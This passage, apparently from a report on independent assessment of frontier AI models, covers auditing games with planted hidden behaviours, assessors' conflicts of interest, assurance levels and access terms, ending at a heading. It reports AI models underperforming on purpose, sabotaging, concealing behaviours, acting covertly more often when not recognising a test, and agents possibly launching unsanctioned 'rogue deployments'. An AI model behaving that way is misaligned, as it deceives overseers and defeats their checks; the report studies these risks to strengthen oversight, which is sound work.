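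Sheshadri and colleagues made repeated testing possible on a larger scale. They released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the investigator:

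| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper model; the target continues a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Helper model; the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper model; the target must begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

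The last two tools made the investigator worse. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and often asked about Petri's suggestions when they did. Honesty steering led models to report faults they didn't have. Because a good tool doesn't guarantee a good assessor, a buyer should test assessors with the tools they will use.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator's success rate averaged 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The rate averaged 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger kind. An assessor could therefore score twice as high because the referee chose an easier way to plant the behaviour.

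Assessors did much worse in the UK test by Taylor and colleagues. It used two underperforming models and three sound ones that the opposing team had designed as decoys. Three or four assessors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three sound models. In a second phase, they received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right, still slightly worse than flipping a coin. They also found that training a model on a single correct answer to the task brought out the full ability of both underperformers, although it sometimes improved sound models too. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had a single team and only ten models, including five from a practice round.

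*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with a very different result. Within two hours, one person working with an automated auditor correctly identified which three of five models were saboteurs. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The automated auditor alone identified only one of them. It had flagged damning behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but those findings were lost in the averages and summaries of about 2,100 transcripts per model. The person found the behaviour by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

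Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so Anthropic's result is probably more than luck. It is evidence that this audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but the UK result is a reason to be less confident that it can catch one that hides its capabilities.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The way a flaw is planted can make it easier to find than a natural one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to train models to believe false facts. They could often discover the false fact by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs, because the documents had presented the fact as surprising. An assessor who knew this trick could score well without being any better at finding real problems.

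Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a habit in a model affects how easily interpretability tools can reveal it. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often. Ease of detection still varied widely. A habit was often harder to reveal when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary training than when they had added it afterwards, and it was usually far harder to reveal when a model had learned it from another model's answers.

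Natural behaviour may also leave different traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI predictors whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games gave the predictors no advantage over reading the conversation.

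The study suggests that a planted habit often shows up in a model's internal activity as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely reveal how it is connected to the behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that success with such tools on planted flaws will carry over to natural ones. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a flaw, and the predictors could not run experiments as an assessor would. The study therefore does not show that assessors who do well in auditing games do badly on real models.

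Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking planted-flaw models for realism. The model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as it did before the flaw was planted. They tried this on 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, sex or age. Realism was related to how visible the bias was, but the direction varied with the type of bias and the measure of realism. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, whereas models with a bias about sex revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability.

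A buyer therefore can't apply a standard discount to a score on planted flaws. Direct training may make some flaws harder to find than natural ones, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their own models. The safest course is to plant flaws in several ways, report the detection rate for each, and see how much the conclusion depends on the method. If the team that found 60% of planted flaws would find only 30% of natural ones, its clean report would lower a 10% risk to 7.2%, not to the 4.3% calculated earlier.

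### Scoring assessors when nobody knows the answer

Some questions have no known answer to check against, such as how many flaws a real model contains or whether a test was thorough enough. One option is to have a second team repeat the assessment without seeing the first team's results. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Team A found six of B's ten, so its detection rate is about 60%, and the model probably has about 12/0.6 = 20 flaws. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four probably remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

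The estimate is sound only if the flaws A finds are no easier for B to find than the rest. Two teams that use the same methods will both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so their findings will overlap heavily and the estimate of how many flaws remain will be too low. A buyer should therefore choose a second team with different training and tools. Regulators can also repeat a random sample of assessments, as researchers did with pollution audits in India.

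When assessors give verdicts instead of lists of flaws, the buyer must allow for agreement by chance. Two assessors who each pass 90% of models at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, their agreement is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses a panel of AI judges with an agreement statistic, and warns that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. Two runs given the same context might therefore agree because of that context.

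Paying assessors for agreeing with the majority would give anyone with an unpopular view a reason to hide it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose 20 experts read the transcripts of the invented test and say whether it left out an important kind of attack. Each also predicts how many will say yes. Six experts, or 30%, say yes, but the average prediction was 15%. The main part of the score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

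yes: ln(0.30/0.15) ≈ +0.69

no: ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19

The minority earns more. An expert who has noticed a gap has reason to think that others noticed it too, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than people who saw no gap predict. She should therefore expect an honest answer to pay best. The proof assumes very many respondents who start from the same beliefs. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

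A related method, peer prediction, can work with two experts. It pays expert A if her report helps to predict expert B's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this score:

A's score = ln P(B's report, given A's report) − ln P(B's report)

Suppose that in 30% of such tests both experts would see a gap, in 50% neither would, and in the remaining 20% just one of them would, equally often A or B. Before A reports, there is a 40% chance that B will report a gap. If A reports one, the chance rises to 75%. If B then does report a gap, A earns ln(0.75/0.40), or 0.63. The four possible scores for A are:

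| | B reports a gap | B reports no gap |
|---|---|---|
| A reports a gap | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| A reports no gap | −0.88 | +0.33 |

If B is honest, A can expect 0.25 for reporting a gap she has seen and −0.57 for denying it. If she has seen no gap, she can expect 0.13 for saying so and −0.62 for claiming she has seen one. She does better by being honest in both cases, and the buyer never needs to know whether there was a gap.

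This also means the method can't correct a mistake that both experts make. If they learned from the same handbook, and it overlooks a class of attack, they will honestly report no gap and each earn 0.33.

Experts can earn even more by colluding. If they agree always to report a gap, each earns 0.63 every time, compared with an average of 0.18 for honest work. A scorer who knew of this agreement would expect B to report a gap whatever A said, and would pay nothing. But the experts could instead agree to report a gap whenever the transcript has an even number of pages. A scorer who learned the probabilities from their past reports would see that about half mention a gap and that the two experts always match. Each expert would then earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, without reading the transcript.

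Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their proof covers experts who either report their own answer or distort it, so it does not cover a pact based on page numbers. They also show that experts with differing beliefs have little to gain from lying if the pool is large and varied enough.

One study applied peer prediction to language models answering questions from 85 fields, with a small model estimating how well one answer predicted another. A small model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which models rank anonymised answers, including their own. This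 collects opinions but doesn't give the models the same incentive to be honest.

Both studies evaluated language models, which had not agreed on a way to cheat. But human assessors in a small market may know one another, and many will have learned the same methods. A buyer who pays them by peer prediction could include some tests with planted gaps, without saying which tests those are. Assessors who had agreed to answer by page number would miss about half of the planted gaps, and the buyer could detect this because the buyer knows where the gaps are.

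## Choosing and paying an independent assessor

A planted-flaw test measures what an assessor can find, but not how much the assessor will report to a client that wants to launch next month and will soon decide whom to hire for the next test.

In the invented case, the developer chose the outside team and paid its fee. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls a contracted evaluator like this "second-party".

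### How clients put pressure on assessors

A contract can easily forbid a bonus for a clean report, but the prospect of repeat business gives the assessor a similar incentive without any offer or threat from the developer. Suppose the developer buys a $400,000 test every year, and the assessor estimates its chance of winning the next contract at 80% after a clean report and 30% after a damaging one. A damaging report then costs the assessor $200,000 in expected fees next year alone.

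An assessor that charges nothing still needs access to models, and a developer that dislikes a report can give its next model to another assessor. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A non-profit may feel this pressure more than a commercial firm because it exists to study these models. Its staff may sincerely believe that softening one report is justified if it lets them see the next model.

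Developers recruit from the same small group of specialists that assessors do, and they can usually pay more. A tester who hopes to work for the developer therefore has a reason to be agreeable, even if the assessing firm that employs her does not.

Testers can skew an assessment towards the client without lying. They constantly decide whether an odd result deserves another day's work, or whether to call a weakness "serious" or "moderate". Someone who would rather not upset the client may settle the doubtful cases in its favour.

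Credit ratings are the best-known precedent. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid the fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Conflicts of interest don't fully explain these downgrades, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

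An older change in the same industry gives cleaner evidence. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, and its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

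### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and described the test in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

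Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for two years under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings.
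- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed closely with the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors often reported emissions just below the limit when the real level was well above it.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by one group having more honest auditors.

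Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some auditors under the old rules charged too little to cover the cost of the measurements they claimed to have made, so the flat fee may have helped simply by being larger.

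### What could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it requires only a body with the authority to collect and distribute the money. It doesn't require a large supply of assessors or the release of any secrets.

Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same measurements. Testing whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents takes both chemists and people who can break AI safeguards, and there may be only three suitable teams. But even a random draw among three would remove the incentive to soften a report in the invented case, because each team would have a one-in-three chance of the next contract whatever it wrote. A damaging report would no longer cost it $200,000. The developer could vet all three teams in advance to protect its secrets. Another body would have to control the list, because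 a developer that could remove a team would regain its influence.

Re-checks are in one way easier for AI than for smoke, because the developer can keep an exact copy of build 4.2.1, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. But no standard instrument measures undiscovered weaknesses as one measures dust in a chimney. Re-checkers should therefore read transcripts, repeat some attempts and use planted flaws. They need access to the same confidential systems, which developers may be reluctant to give to another organisation.

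Accuracy bonuses are safe only when someone knows the right answer. A buyer could pay the team for each planted flaw it finds and deduct money for false alarms. But paying for each weakness reported in the real model would encourage the team to exaggerate.

The greatest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to submit to audits, and the reports went to an authority that could close them, while most AI developers submit voluntarily. A developer that disliked the assessor drawn for it could cancel the test, and one that received an honest, damaging report might change nothing. Better incentives for assessors could therefore make AI reports more truthful without making models much safer.

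### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for assessors who work inside developers:

1. Assessors must be meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Frontier developers must not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
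2. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the developer's staff.
3. Assessors should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with limited redactions.
4. Developers must not retaliate against assessors for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Assessors need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive a harsh report.
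5. Assessors should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties can remain off limits.

The ban on payments that depend on findings would allow the invented team's $400,000 fee if the developer owed it whatever the result. It also wouldn't stop the developer from quietly hiring another assessor the next year. The condition on retaliation comes closer to preventing that, but it includes no way for an assessor to prove why it lost the work.

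The ban on other business resembles a rule that the United States adopted in 2002, after the Enron scandal, which bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would exclude some large consultancies and leave more of the market to specialist organisations. Several signatories run such organisations, so they have an interest in the rule, although it is sensible on its merits.

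The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of turning such conditions into standard terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have each applied or begun to adopt it. METR staff also helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He describes billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities that fund assessors, while staff move between the companies, charities and assessors. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre and a philanthropic organisation that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism, and now runs Guidelight, a Forum member. He asks how readers would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for the companies'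 inspectors.

The comparison gives the public good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show which way the money would bias a report. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want reassuring findings, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. The same person could be both. To learn whether either bias exists, somebody would have to compare findings on the same model by assessors with different funders, or re-check a random sample of their work.

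People involved in the Forum responded to the November post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he says he received no further reply. In December, he examined the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and identified several gaps.

AEF-1 requires assessors to state whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The question doesn't cover people who have just left, recently finished a consulting contract or are discussing a job. METR's team for assessing Anthropic before Anthropic's planned IPO included someone who was discussing a job with the company, but METR still answered "No". Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

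Another clause bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the assessor, but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's stake could also make an assessor too harsh, which would be unfair to the developer without making the assessment more useful to readers.

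Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is also weak on conflicts of interest involving relatives, friends and colleagues, and donors who own stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves their AI company and starts an assessment organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal these conflicts.

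AEF-1 does have a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and an honest assessor would report all of these under it. METR disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned about them. But the general requirement depends on assessors recognising their own conflicts, so specific questions are still useful. The Forum could easily add some about recent jobs, job talks, relatives and donors.

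Wanting future access creates a conflict of interest that is harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot solve it. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every assessor that wants to see the next model has the same conflict. A contract that guaranteed access to the next three models, and listed the only grounds for ending that access, would postpone the problem until the third model. A legal right of access for approved assessors would remove most of the problem.

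### Who should pay

Assessors get money and help from five main sources, each of which gives somebody a different kind of influence:

| Source | Example | Who could withdraw it after a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | Anthropic pays Accenture | The developer |
| Donations | METR and AVERI | Donors, some of whom may own shares in developers |
| Free use of models | Developers supply METR | The developer |
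| Public money | The European AI Office pays METR for technical help | A government or public body |
| Pooled levy | A proposed AI Assessment Fund | Whoever runs the fund, or a developer that leaves it |

METR takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

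AVERI, Brundage's institute, has a looser policy. The Decoder reports that AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes as people who "know where the bodies are buried". Such donors may well want tougher scrutiny of their employers, but many AI employees own shares in their companies, so METR's ban is easier to defend to a sceptical reader.

Developers give METR free use of their models, which supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Free use of a model to test that same model is a form of access, but free use for METR's other work is closer to a payment, since METR would otherwise have to buy it. An assessor could show this dependence by publishing what the free use would have cost at normal prices.

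Donations can carry indirect conflicts too. In September 2026, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* described an allegation by the writer Kevin Bass that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that in turn support METR. Protos did not verify this. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR names neither organisation in its published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete.

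Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a damning report cut that valuation by a tenth, the stake could lose up to $770 million. That possible loss would put pressure on an assessor only if the assessor expected a donor to respond by cutting its funding, and the stake is not evidence that any donor would.

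Public money frees assessors from relying on developers and donors for funding, but governments have interests of their own. A government that has promised voters an AI boom may not welcome a report that delays a national company's product. Several governments could share the cost, so that no single one could end the work by withdrawing its money.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. If six developers contributed equally, one that left after a harsh report would reduce the fund's income by a sixth, whereas a developer that paid its assessor directly could withdraw the whole fee. But if the developers also ran the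 fund, they might all prefer lenient assessors. A compulsory levy run by a public body, with someone other than the developers choosing the assessors, would be much closer to the Gujarat system.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the Forum published its letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes it as testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

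Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group and a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt the models that Faculty will assess, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. This is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that assessors have no other significant business with frontier developers.

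Anthropic said it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also plans to use other assessors, and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

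These are reasonable grounds for hiring a large consultancy quickly, but they don't remove the conflict. Accenture's size does give it one advantage, since it could lose Anthropic's assessment fees and remain a very large company, while the invented team might not survive losing a major client. But Accenture's wider AI consulting business could suffer too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic. If Accenture came to assess both developers, it would have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with both.

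A second assessor with different conflicts of interest would help. In October 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR has no consulting practice to protect, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If METR and Faculty separately examined the same safeguard and reached the same conclusion, readers could trust it more than a conclusion from either alone. Anthropic could also let an outside body choose which parts of Faculty's work METR re-checks.

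### A checklist for independence

The EU's AI Office has published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence external assessors should have. Until regulators settle such requirements, buyers and readers will have to judge assessors for themselves. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, contains a useful test. Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less.

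No assessor is likely to do well on every question below. An insurer might accept a developer paying the assessor directly if an outside body had re-checked a random sample of the assessor's work. The insurer should be much more cautious if the developer chose the assessor, pays it and could end its access at any time.

1. Who chose the assessor? An outside body or a random draw is best. If the developer chose, it should say which other assessors it considered.
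2. Does any payment depend on the result? The contract should fix the fee in advance and make it payable even if the report delays the launch.
3. What share of the assessor's income comes from this developer? The figure should include other business and the normal price of any free model use.
4. Does the assessor, or its parent company, sell products or services that would lose value if the model turned out to be unsafe?
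5. Who are the largest donors or investors, and do they own substantial stakes in this developer or its competitors?
6. Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with either during the assessment?
7. Do team members' partners, close relatives or recent business associates have a financial interest in the result?
8. Can the developer end access after a harsh report? The contract should guarantee future access for a fixed period and list the grounds for ending it.
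9. Who controls the final wording of the report, including any summary?
10. Has anyone independent re-checked the assessor's work, and has the assessor ever published a finding that a client disliked?

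## Agreeing access, assurance level and publication rights

Even an assessor with no conflicts of interest can produce a misleading report if the developer gives the assessor too little access or can remove findings from the report. The contract between them settles both matters. Brundage and colleagues found that developers normally grant access through individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees.

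### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and take less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, its written reasoning, an overview of its safeguards and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 |
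| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full, training data, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

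At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, switch off some safeguards to see what the model does without them, read the documents they receive and interview a few key people. They can find dangers that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between the developer's policies and its documents. They can't tell whether employees follow those documents, and they will probably miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out.

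The hypothetical test cost $400,000, which is within the range for AAL-1, but its team had less access than AAL-1 requires. The team attacked only one build, through the public interface, with every safeguard switched on. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the risk that an audit correctly finds that a public product behaves well but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

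At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests, look for deliberate underperformance, check that the audited model is the one customers use, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. This can expose carelessness, breaches of internal rules, and results the developer picked because they looked good.

Auditors can miss problems outside their sample. Suppose a developer ran 200 internal safety tests and misreported four. An auditor who repeats 20 tests, chosen at random, has about a 35% chance of picking at least one of the four. Repeating 60 would raise the chance to about 76%. If the developer chooses which tests the auditor repeats, the chance could be zero.

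AAL-3 auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. They should catch most concealment, unless the developer has tampered with the monitoring or several parties have colluded. AAL-4 auditors assume the developer has large resources and will take any opportunity to cheat. Several separate teams verify the findings, inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need such audits to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

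At the lower levels, AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A clean report at either level is therefore evidence against mistakes and sloppiness, but only weak evidence against fraud. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already provide.

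In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, AAL-1 was the peak of current practice, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. An insurer who suspected a developer of hiding a training run therefore could not have bought an audit designed to find it.

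### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that tests based only on a model's answers are losing value because models increasingly recognise tests. White-box access is the ability to examine and alter a model's internal workings.

One of Apollo's examples is its earlier experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. Deleting remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. An assessor who could only send questions and read answers could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the reasoning while the model works.

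Assessors also need more than a model's written reasoning to detect when it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken ones, so an assessor who saw only the model's words would have missed most of the signs.

Apollo therefore asks for at least the model's unedited reasoning, permission to train it further, versions with fewer safeguards, and its intermediate activations (its internal states while producing an answer). If a developer has a tool that makes its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, Apollo wants outsiders to have whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

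Access to training data and logs also matters. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone who can see the training data can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

If the developer's researchers needed to see a model's internal activity to conclude that it was safe, an outside evaluator needs the same access to check that conclusion. This is true even if recognising a test doesn't change how the model behaves. Apollo tells evaluators to assume that test recognition always has a material effect on results, which goes further than the evidence. In OpenAI's later comparison of tests with real programming work, models behaved worse in the tests, and other researchers have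 found little effect. More access helps evaluators check a conclusion but doesn't guarantee that they reach the right one. In the UK institute's auditing game, assessors who could train the models classified only two of five correctly.

### The case for limits

Developers fear that assessors will carry trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having employees watch embedded assessors as they work, and barring assessors from working at more than one company at a time. The fear is reasonable, since METR alone has assessed four of the largest developers within a month. Theft is also a danger. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and each person given access to a model's files is another possible source of a leak.

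Both proposed restrictions would make assessments worse. An employee who watches the assessment learns what the assessor is looking for, and her colleagues may speak less freely with her there. Barring assessors from working at two companies at once would shrink an already small pool of specialists and make it harder to compare developers. Brundage and colleagues instead want secure testing environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests.

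Physical controls can protect secrets at a lower cost. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Companies considering a merger similarly have a separate "clean team" read confidential files and take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Software that lets two parties run a test without revealing their secrets to each other is less mature. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

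A good reason to keep a document out of a public report often doesn't justify withholding it from an assessor who would read it on a company laptop in a locked room, so a contract should treat publication and assessor access as separate decisions. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

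### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

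Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, with access to their unedited reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how employees used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a joint report. The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed the developer's approval to publish.

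Any company could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with developers affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

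These pressures all favour a milder report, so METR's warning that small rogue deployments were plausible is easier to trust than its reassurance that agents could not have made such deployments robust. The lack of comparisons between the four companies does not show that they were equally safe.

### The Hugging Face investigation

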